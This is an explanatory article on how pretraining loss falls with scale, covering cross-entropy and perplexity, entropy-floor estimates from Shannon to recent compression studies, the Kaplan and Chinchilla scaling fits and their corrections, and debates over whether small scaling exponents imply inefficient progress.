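# How falling pretraining loss translates into useful capabilities

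## What pretraining loss measures and how it falls with scale

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. This stage is called pretraining, and the pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error on text outside its training set. The loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers use more parameters, text and computing power.

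Pretraining loss falls slowly as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Two large models may differ in loss by only a few hundredths of a nat, the usual unit of loss.

Whether lower loss brings useful capabilities matters for forecasts of AI progress. Arguments for short timelines, meaning the arrival within a few years of AI systems that can do most human intellectual work, often start from the growth of computing power. More computing power in pretraining directly lowers loss, so these arguments also need to assume that each small fall in loss brings a worthwhile gain in skill. If that is false, more computing power only makes models slightly better at predicting web text. Forecasters who extrapolate measured abilities don't need this assumption, though they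 need some reason to expect the trend to last. Kaplan and colleagues left the question open. They compared the loss curve to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't reveal the particular technologies behind it, and suggested that smooth improvement in loss may likewise hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. This is a reason to look for such changes, but not yet evidence that they occur.

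### Tokens, nats and bits

The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or parts of words, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into them using a fixed vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) says vocabularies usually have tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries and an average English token is about four bytes, where one byte stores a plain letter or space. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their web text averaged 4.3 characters per token and 1.4 tokens per word.

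Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the" and the next token is "cup". A model that gave "cup" a probability of 0.25 has a loss on this token of −ln 0.25, or 1.386. A better model that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. These losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same losses are 2 bits and 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and a probability of one in a thousand would give a loss of 6.9 nats. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurred.

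Cross-entropy loss is the average of this quantity over a long text:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and q is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e^L when L is in nats. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.00 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.95 corresponds to 7.03.

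The same small drop in average loss can come from very different changes in a model's predictions. If a model doubles the probability of the right token in one case out of twenty, as in the "cup" example, and its other predictions stay the same, its loss falls by about 0.035 nats. Raising the probability of every right token by 3.5 percent lowers the loss by about the same amount. A user might well notice the first change but not the second.

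To compare results across tokenizers, researchers usually convert to bits per byte or, what is nearly the same for English, bits per character. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, give the formula:

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (nats per token) / ln 2

A loss of 2.00 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token. At 4.3 characters per token, that is 0.67 bits per character, and a fall of 0.05 nats per token is a fall of 0.017 bits per character. GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, so a loss of 2.00 nats per token on that text is 0.85 bits per byte.

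### The entropy floor

No predictor can bring the loss on ordinary text to zero, because the preceding words don't always determine the next one. For example, "cup" and "pot" might each follow some context half the time, while a model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The model's loss is then 2 bits when "cup" occurs and 0.415 bits when "pot" does, an average of 1.21 bits. A predictor that used the true probabilities would still average 1 bit because of the uncertainty in the text, so the model's error accounts for the other 0.21 bits.

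The split holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's. Then

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used this identity in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* to interpret their loss curves. They called the constant that a curve approaches the irreducible loss, which corresponds to the entropy, and the rest of the loss the reducible loss.

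The fitted constant can be read as the true entropy only by assuming, as the paper explicitly does, that a transformer, the standard design for language models, would match the data distribution exactly if its size and data grew without limit. The constant could be estimated for images and video but not for language, because loss was not clearly levelling off even in the largest language models of the time. Later estimates for language disagree with one another.

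The floor also depends on the information given to the predictor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines it as the entropy of the output given the input, so it includes uncertainty due to relevant facts missing from the input. For example, someone who had seen the teapot might have known that "cup" was coming.

### Two formulas for the fall

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text and fitted plain power laws to the results:

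L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095, with D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050, with C_c = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days

N is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, assuming the developer divides them in the best way. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law applies when the other resources are plentiful. The powers are called scaling exponents. N_c, D_c and C_c are the amounts at which the formulas would give a loss of 1 nat. They change with the tokenizer, so they have no deeper meaning. By the first law, doubling the parameters from 750 million to 1.5 billion lowers the loss from 2.43 to 2.30 nats.

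Under these formulas, the loss approaches zero as the number of parameters grows, which cannot be right. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves must flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it in their runs.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

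L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the entropy floor. The term A/N^α is the loss that remains because a model with N parameters cannot represent the true distribution, however well it is trained. B/D^β is the loss that remains because training stops after D tokens. A and B set the size of the two terms, while α and β determine how fast each one shrinks as N and D grow. The exponents are much larger than Kaplan's, but the two sets are not directly comparable because Kaplan's describe the decline of the whole loss rather than the reducible part alone.

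The published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their curve followed the points much more closely. Part of the original error came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from an optimiser that stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) provides a third set of constants, from fitting the same formula to runs on C4, a different collection of web text, with the two exponents held equal.

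| Fit | E (nats) | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 text | 1.87 | 521 | 0.353 | 1,488 | 0.353 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The corrections barely change its predicted loss, but they lower the estimate of how much of that loss further scaling could remove. The published constants give a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats, and the corrected ones give 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 (the terms are rounded). Further scaling could remove 0.25 nats according to the published constants, but only 0.16 according to the corrected ones.

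Some researchers doubt the form of the equation too. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that it often fits worse than separate curves for N and D, each with its own floor, and that it has little theory behind it. They object more strongly to leaving out the floor, which in their experiments could make an exponent look less than half its correct size. Forecasting the next generation of models also means extrapolating to more compute than the fitted runs used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes Hoffmann's own runs well, but that its predictions get worse as this gap in compute widens.

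### What a loss figure depends on

A loss of 1.94 nats is hard to interpret without knowing the text, the tokenizer and the context length. The text has the most visible effect. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss on the parts of the Pile and found 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.48 on court opinions, 1.03 on chat logs and 1.11 on generated mathematics problems. These losses differ by a factor of about three, so a change in the mixture of test documents could easily outweigh the gain from a larger model.

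Loss in nats per token isn't comparable across models with different vocabularies, because longer tokens carry more information each. Gao and colleagues recommended bits per byte because they believed it avoided this problem. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute that in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They consider untrained models that spread probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so they should all have the same loss, but with two published tokenizers that both have vocabularies of 200,000, their losses differ by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text.

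Among 85 versions of one network, each trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer, bits per byte correlated only weakly with test scores. The strongest correlation, on school mathematics problems, was −0.30. Bits per byte is still a sound measure of how far a model can compress a text, and this result doesn't show how well it tracks ability when a family of models grows with its tokenizer fixed. But small gaps between different developers' loss figures should not be read as gaps in ability.

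The lowest attainable loss also depends on context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use. Kaplan and colleagues averaged their losses over contexts of 1,024 tokens, combining early positions, which have little preceding text, with later ones. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the lowest attainable loss falls as the context grows, using the losses of well-trained models as upper bounds. The excess over its final value shrank as a power of the context length, with an exponent of 0.325 for simple generated stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Doubling the context therefore removes about 20 and 17 percent of the excess, respectively.

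### Base models, post-training and downstream tasks

The scaling formulas describe base models, which have only been pretrained and which continue text. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers apply post-training, which no longer optimises for low loss on ordinary text. They train the model further on worked examples of good answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and is adjusted according to the score each one receives. A downstream task is any test or job other than predicting ordinary text, such as an exam or a programming assignment. A gain in skill counts as useful only if it appears on downstream tasks.

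Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a first sense of how much improvement in capability accompanies a small drop in loss. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training text. On the Pile's web pages, Chinchilla's loss was 0.667 bits per byte against Gopher's 0.691, a gap of roughly 0.06 nats per token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as an improvement of more than 7 percent over Gopher. It is harder to say whether the lower loss produced this improvement, because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser and trained on far more text, which helps on an exam of that kind.

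## Measuring how predictable text can be

The entropy floor limits how much further a better model could reduce loss. It can't be observed directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word. Researchers estimate it by asking people to guess or bet on the next letter, by measuring how far a model can compress a text, or by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extending it. Betting and compression give upper bounds, so the floor may be well below their results. Guessing gives a range. A fitted curve estimates the floor itself, but the estimate is accurate only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

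### Guessing and betting

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first well-known estimate in 1951. In his experiment a person reads a passage and guesses the next letter until the guess is right, and the experimenter writes down how many guesses it took. An identical guesser could rebuild the whole text from these numbers, so the text can't contain more information than they do. If fᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy H per letter lies between two bounds:

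Σ i (fᵢ − fᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

Suppose a reader gets 80 percent of letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. The bounds are then 0.40 and 0.72 bits per letter, and two different kinds of text could produce these same guess counts. If every letter were an 80–20 choice between two options, the entropy would be 0.72 bits. If 60 percent of letters were certain and the other 40 percent were 50–50 choices, it would be 0.40 bits.

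*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (Guerrero, 2009) gives Shannon's result as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter for 100-letter sequences without punctuation or capitals. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would need 4.75 bits. When people do the guessing, only the upper bound is reliable, because the lower bound assumes that they always guess letters in order of their true probability.

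Thomas Cover and Roger King had subjects bet on the next letter instead of guessing it. Before each letter, subjects divided their capital among 27 symbols, and the correct one paid 27 times the stake. Someone who put half their money on the correct letter would multiply their capital by 13.5 instead of 27, and that factor of two counts as a loss of 1 bit. Staking a fraction b on the correct letter gives a loss of −log₂ b bits, the same as that of a model that gave the letter a probability of b. Guerrero reports their estimate as 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character. Because the estimate is a bettor's loss, it is an upper bound on the text's entropy, and language models have since gone far below it.

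Counting letter sequences without a guesser works badly. Guerrero counted blocks of characters in 21 novels, totaling 20.3 million characters, and estimated 1.58 bits per character. But most long blocks occur only once even in a long novel, so the estimated uncertainty about the next character fell to zero at 8 to 11 characters per block and was negative for longer blocks, which is impossible.

### Compression by a model

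A language model can replace the human guesser. Arithmetic coding compresses a text using the model's probabilities, with about −log₂ q bits for each token to which the model gave probability q. The compressed file is therefore about as long as the model's total loss in bits, and anyone with the same model can recover the text exactly. No lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the text, so the model's average loss is an upper bound on that entropy.

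*LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to compress text. On text8, a sample of Wikipedia in lower-case letters, the model's loss was 0.709 bits per character and the compressed text took 0.710. The best conventional compressor cited in the paper needed 1.2. LLaMA-7B had probably been trained on the same Wikipedia articles, but its loss was still about 0.85 on a book that Project Gutenberg released in May 2023, after the model was trained.

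The upper bound holds only for text the model has not seen. A model that has memorised a passage can predict it better than anyone could predict new text of the same kind, so its loss may fall below the floor. This is an ongoing problem with public test texts, which often end up in training data.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 925 stories from Reddit and measured 2.56 nats per token, or between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. To try to explain this number, they had a language model split each story into a few coherent chunks and keep splitting those until it reached small groups of words or single tokens. They compared the resulting trees with a random model that cuts each chunk into at most K pieces, with every arrangement of the cuts equally likely.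 The entropy of these random trees grows in proportion to the length of the text, at a rate that depends only on K. The random model best fitted the stories' chunk sizes at K = 4, which gives a rate of about 2.5 nats per token.

The agreement between 2.56 and 2.5 is weak evidence about the floor. The tree entropy counts ways of dividing a text and leaves out the choice of words, so it isn't clear why the two numbers should be equal. The 2.56 is also one model's loss, and a better model could lower it without changing the 2.5. The differences between kinds of text are more informative. The best K was 2 or 3 for children's stories and 6 for modern poetry, and the entropy rates measured with language models also rose from children's stories through fiction to poetry.

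### Longer contexts lower the floor

Shannon believed that the uncertainty per letter levelled off after about 100 letters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) tested this by measuring the loss per character of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as the preceding text grew longer. On web text from C4, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters. Three of the four models gave nearly identical curves beyond 1,000 characters, which makes it less likely that the decline is specific to one model. The loss on poetry was higher and did seem to level off.

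The researchers also checked for long-range structure without a model. They counted how often pairs of characters occur together at a given distance and found small but measurable correlations across thousands of characters. These correlations alone don't prove that a distant passage directly helps predict the next word, because they could arise indirectly, through the text in between. The continuing fall in loss is better evidence that it does.

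About half of the fall in average uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty, and the rest came from gradual improvement on the other tokens. When the researchers trained their own model, its loss at short contexts soon approached its final value, while its loss at long contexts fell much more slowly. So some of the small reductions in loss late in training reflect better use of distant text, which could matter for work with long documents.

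English therefore has no single entropy floor, and an estimate for contexts of 500 characters doesn't apply to contexts of 10,000. Scheibner and colleagues consider their web-text curve compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero as the context grows without limit, though the decline is much slower than earlier data suggested. They also warn that the differences between genres may partly reflect the models' training data.

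### Extending loss curves

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) studied what share of a model's reducible loss an ensemble removes by averaging the predictions of several models. They needed a floor to calculate that share.

They evaluated five families of models on web pages from an August 2026 crawl, selected to reduce overlap with the models' training data. They fitted a separate curve to each family, requiring all the curves to approach the same floor. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte. To see how firmly the data fixed this value, they refitted the curves with other floors and found that those from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well.

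DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had already reached a loss of 0.334 on the same text. If that loss is a valid upper bound, the top of the range is impossible, so the researchers cut the range off at 0.334. At the central estimate, only 5 percent of the model's loss can still be removed. That share is 22 percent at the low end of the range and zero at the high end. Even with 28 groups of models, the fit barely constrains how much loss is left to remove.

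Such an estimate can fail. The researchers had earlier used a floor of 0.437 nats per byte for C4, but GLM-4.5-Base, another open model, scored 0.417 on their C4 sample. Either the extrapolated floor was too high or the model had been trained on some of the text, which dates from 2019. The researchers replaced the figure in their later C4 analysis.

A separate estimate covered FineWeb-Edu, web text selected for educational quality, with only 512 bytes of context. The extrapolated floor was 0.593 bits per byte, and Kimi-K2-Base, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the lowest measured loss at 0.638. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.682, about twice as far above the estimated floor. On the recent web pages, with contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, DeepSeek's model did better, scoring 0.481 bits per byte to Kimi-K2-Base's 0.491. Both the text and the context length differed between the two tests,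 so we can't tell which caused the reversal. But the reversal does show that a gap of a few hundredths of a bit per byte on one corpus can't establish which model predicts text better in general.

| Source | Text | Method | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Printed English, letters and spaces | Human guessing | 0.6–1.3 |
| Cover and King | English | Human betting | 1.25–1.35 |
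| Valmeekam and colleagues | Book released in 2023 | Loss of LLaMA-7B | 0.85 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit stories | Loss of Llama-3.3-70B | about 0.9–1.2 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, 512-byte context | Best measured loss | 0.638 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, 512-byte context | Extrapolated floor | 0.593 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Recent web pages, up to 1,024 tokens | Best measured loss | 0.481 |
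| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Recent web pages, up to 1,024 tokens | Extrapolated floor | 0.458 (0.375–0.481) |

The two extrapolated floors differ by 0.135 bits per byte, three times the distance between Kimi-K2-Base and its floor on FineWeb-Edu. Claims that models are close to the limit therefore need to specify the text and context length.

The two Chinchilla fits show the same sensitivity with a single set of training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues raised the estimated floor by about 8 percent, which cut Chinchilla's estimated reducible loss by more than a third. The relative disagreement grows as models improve. A model with a loss of 1.85 nats on that text would have 0.16 nats left to remove under the original floor of 1.69, but only 0.03 under the corrected floor of 1.82.

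The two fits differ less in their predictions for the next step. Suppose a developer used ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text, which takes about a hundred times the compute. The original constants predict a 0.12 nat fall in loss, and the corrected ones predict 0.09. The floor therefore matters less for forecasting the next few models than for estimating how much improvement remains in total. Assuming a higher floor also makes the fitted exponents larger.

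### Uncertainty that more context can remove

Some of the uncertainty below which no model can go is due to missing facts, and someone could supply them. Majumdar separates this part from the rest. Let X be the input, Y the desired output and H(Y) the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling, R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y), as the share of the uncertainty that the input removes, and divides the shortfall in two:

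1 − R* = I(Cᵣ; Y | X)/H(Y) + I(Cᵤ; Y | X, Cᵣ)/H(Y)

Cᵣ is relevant information that exists but is missing from the input, such as the rest of a codebase or a fact in a database. Cᵤ stands for matters with no settled answer, such as which of two endings makes the better story. The first term is the resolvable gap, which retrieving documents or asking the user a question can close without changing the model. The second term is the subjective gap, which no additional context can close.

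Majumdar looked for this pattern in published test scores. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models had nearly equal scores, well below the maximum. On the mathematics benchmarks where the leaders were nearly tied, the top scores were close to perfect. This fits the theory, though inconsistent grading of the writing tests could produce the same result. The boundary between the two gaps also isn't sharp. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as information that someone could provide, even though taste looks subjective.

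The entropy floor for tokens does not limit how well a model can perform a task. Two programmers can write the same function with different variable names, so the next token of a program is uncertain even when the task is completely specified. Majumdar treats programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, and by that standard the reliability ceiling for a fully specified programming task is 1. A model could solve the task every time while its loss on programmers' actual code stayed well above zero.

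### People as next-token predictors

If people predicted text better than models do, their loss would be a natural target, since a model that reached it might be expected to have human-level ability. An often-cited 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12 per word, against 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3, a gap of 0.54 nats. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the human figure to an earlier study in which people rated how human sentences sounded and did not predict any words. Its researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extended it far beyond them.

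In their first experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 participants guess each token in random passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

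Part of the gap exists because people are not used to working with tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62 percent of the total. Memorisation of test passages is a less likely explanation, since the GPT-Neo models were about as accurate on held-out text as on their training text.

Guessing the likeliest token is still not the task that models train on, which is to assign a probability to every token. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the second experiment asked 54 people to compare tokens in pairs. Each saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, and chose how likely the first was to be the real one from eleven options between 1 and 99 percent. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x in that passage, the probability of the true token y follows from such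 ratios:

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but likely tokens contribute most of it, so the researchers estimated it from a few tokens sampled from GPT-2 small. They also weighted the scores so that participants couldn't gain by guessing which token looked machine-written.

People also did worse by this measure than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The exact human loss is uncertain. Sampling so few tokens makes the estimate too low, by up to half a bit in a test on models. People's poor judgement of probabilities and the coarse scale make it too high. The researchers found a gap between people and models much larger than half a bit, and they conclude only that human perplexity is high.

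"Human-level loss" is therefore a poor target for forecasting. Small models passed it years ago, when they still wrote much less coherently than people. People can write well but predict poorly because writing requires only one good continuation, while prediction requires the right probabilities for all the plausible ones, including names and facts that few readers know. Shlegeris and colleagues note that one can construct passages on which people predict better than any model of the time. Anyone using people as a benchmark for the last bits of loss would therefore need to compare them with models on the tokens that require reasoning, rather than on average loss.

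## Reading the small exponents of scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute is only 0.050, but it describes the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. Scaling up language models looks considerably less wasteful when only the reducible loss counts, though it is still expensive. Several writers have concluded from such small exponents that scaling is extremely inefficient, and their arithmetic is correct for the whole loss.

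### Halving the loss

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the pessimistic reading in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05, halving it takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. Kaplan's chart shows the same relationship, with loss falling from 6 to 3 nats as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days. Ord uses the reciprocal of the loss as a measure of accuracy, so compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and training text as the 11th. He says tractable problems in computer science rarely involve powers higher than 3. He repeated the estimate of 20 doublings in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026).

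*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) compares language models with computer simulations in physics, such as Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. Their error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which scientists already consider slow. Coveney and Succi take 0.1 as a generous exponent for language models, and at that exponent cutting the loss tenfold takes ten billion times the resources. They conclude that scaling cannot make these models reliable enough for scientific work. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) calculates that even halving the loss at the same exponent takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources.

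Coveney and Succi define a wall as the point where the exponent changes sign, so that extra resources make the results worse, and they agree that language models have not reached one. They also grant that an exponent of 0.1 is high for a problem with so many dimensions. A typical grid method, which divides space into cells, would have an exponent of 0.002 in 1,000 dimensions.

Halving the loss is also a bigger change than it sounds, because loss is a logarithm. A loss of 6 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 403, and a loss of 3 nats to a perplexity of 20, so the million-fold increase in compute on Kaplan's chart cut the model's effective number of candidates for the next token by a factor of 20. Measuring accuracy by the reciprocal of perplexity would give a much larger exponent for the same runs.

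### Putting the floor back

The main objection to these figures is that they ignore the entropy floor. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.94 nats, and half of that is 0.97, far below the floor of 1.69 in the published fit, so under that formula no amount of compute would halve the loss. The estimate that a million-fold increase would halve the total loss is therefore too optimistic, and it doesn't show how fast the model's own error, the loss above the floor, shrinks.

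Omitting the loss floor matters even for the small models on Kaplan's chart. If the floor on that text were 1.7 nats, a fall in loss from 6 to 3 nats would cut the reducible loss from 4.3 to 1.3 nats, less than a third of its starting value.

Barkeshli and colleagues measured the effect on six models from the open Pythia family, each trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They fitted the models' losses to a power law in the number of parameters, once with an added constant and once without. Including the constant nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They expect the same correction to apply to an exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues obtained without a constant.

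The new exponent is uncertain because the fit uses only six models, and an extra constant always improves a fit to the same points. The constant is also larger than the entropy floor because it includes the extra loss that even an infinitely large model would have after training on only 300 billion tokens, the amount each of the six models saw. Still, the comparison shows that a small exponent may come from the choice of formula.

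The Chinchilla formula gives a corrected exponent for compute. Training takes about 6ND operations. If a developer divides the compute between parameters and text in the best way, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute:

L(C) − E = K × C^−κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β)

The published fit, before rounding, gives an exponent κ of 0.155, and the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give 0.178. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a small neural network to the same runs in place of the formula and got 0.16, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the formula's exact form. These exponents are about three times Kaplan's. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/κ) times the compute, or 49 to 88 times for these exponents. Reducing it tenfold takes between 400,000 and 3 million times the compute.

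### A hundred times Chinchilla's compute

If a developer uses ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text, the parameter term falls from 0.083 to 0.038 nats and the data term from 0.163 to 0.086 under the published constants. With the corrected constants, the parameter term falls from 0.081 to 0.037 and the data term from 0.075 to 0.032.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
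|---|---|---|
| Total loss before | 1.94 nats | 1.97 nats |
| Total loss after | 1.81 nats | 1.89 nats |
| Fall in total loss | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Reducible loss before | 0.247 nats | 0.157 nats |
| Reducible loss after | 0.124 nats | 0.069 nats |
| Fall in reducible loss | 50% | 56% |

The same step is therefore a 6 percent improvement if the floor counts as error and a 50 percent improvement if it doesn't. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants predict a smaller fall in total loss than the original constants do, but they predict that the step removes a larger share of what a model could still learn.

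Kaplan's law predicts that total loss falls 21 percent when compute increases a hundredfold. Because the law has no floor, applying its exponent to models of Chinchilla's size overestimates the improvement in total loss.

Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He calls both steps very perceptible leaps. Under the Chinchilla exponents, 70 times the compute roughly halves the reducible loss, so people may already have seen the effect of one or two such halvings. The comparison is rough because the developer also changed the training text and methods, and GPT-3 was trained on far less text for its size than Chinchilla.

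These predictions also depend on the formula holding outside the range of the training runs it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) tested this on several collections of training runs. On one large collection, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large for models far outside the fitted range as for models within it. A newer formula roughly halved the error within the range but was barely more accurate than the Chinchilla formula far outside it. The direction of the hundredfold example is reliable, but its results aren't precise enough to trust differences of one or two hundredths of a nat.

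### The pedestal effect

Succi and colleagues reply that a floor doesn't rescue the exponents. They call it a "pedestal". Let N be the amount of a resource and x = 1/N, and measure the loss in units of its value at N = 1. Then

L(x) = p + (1 − p)x^α

Here p is the floor as a share of the starting loss, and α is about 1/3, close to the exponents in the Chinchilla formula. They define a running exponent, which is the slope of the loss curve on a chart with logarithmic axes:

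αₚ(x) = x L′(x)/L(x) = α × (1 − p)x^α/L(x)

In the last expression, the fraction on the right is the reducible share of the loss, so the running exponent is α times that share. The exponent is close to 1/3 for very small models and approaches zero as the floor makes up more and more of the loss. Succi and colleagues put the changeover at N = ((1 − p)/p)³. They find that this is well below the size of today's largest models and conclude that the low exponents are the relevant ones.

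The small exponents accurately describe how the total loss falls. Under the published Chinchilla constants, the parameter term drops below the irreducible loss at about 10 million parameters. With unlimited text, the running exponent of the total loss would be 0.107 at 100 million parameters and 0.059 at a billion, on either side of Kaplan's 0.076. So the two sets of exponents may largely describe the same curve, with Kaplan's giving the slope of the total loss over a limited range and Chinchilla's giving the rate at which the reducible part falls. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found something similar for the best model size. It generated artificial results from the Chinchilla formula at the model sizes Kaplan used, excluded embedding parameters as Kaplan did, and recovered a law close to Kaplan's.

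But the running exponent counts unpredictable text as error, which makes it a poor measure of how efficiently a model learns. Suppose we insert the result of a fair coin flip after every token in the training and test text. No model can predict the flips, so they add 0.69 nats to every model's loss per original token. A model that gives each outcome a probability of one half still predicts the rest of the text as well as before, and extra compute still reduces its loss by as many nats. Yet for a model like Chinchilla, the running exponent would fall by about a quarter. A model that had learned the true probability of every token would have a running exponent of zero, and so would a model that had stopped learning halfway.

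Succi and colleagues object to the floor on grounds from numerical analysis, where a sound method should approach the exact solution as its grid gets finer and an error that never vanishes is a sign of a defect. They call this requirement consistency and say that machine learning shouldn't be exempt from it. But a language model's target is a set of probabilities, and the reducible loss is the model's distance from that target. The Chinchilla formula is consistent in their sense because this distance goes to zero as parameters and text grow without limit.

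They add that, even without the consistency requirement, the important question is how quickly the error falls as resources grow. The correction weakens this point but doesn't refute it. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss three times would take between 120,000 and 670,000 times the compute. Nobody could keep that up for long just by adding processors and electricity, even though each halving takes far less compute than the uncorrected exponents imply.

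### The bend in Chinchilla's curve

Ord thinks the Chinchilla results "if anything" make things worse. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each level of compute on logarithmic axes. A pure power law would be a straight line, but their curve flattens slightly. Ord infers that the resources needed for a given improvement grow faster than any power law.

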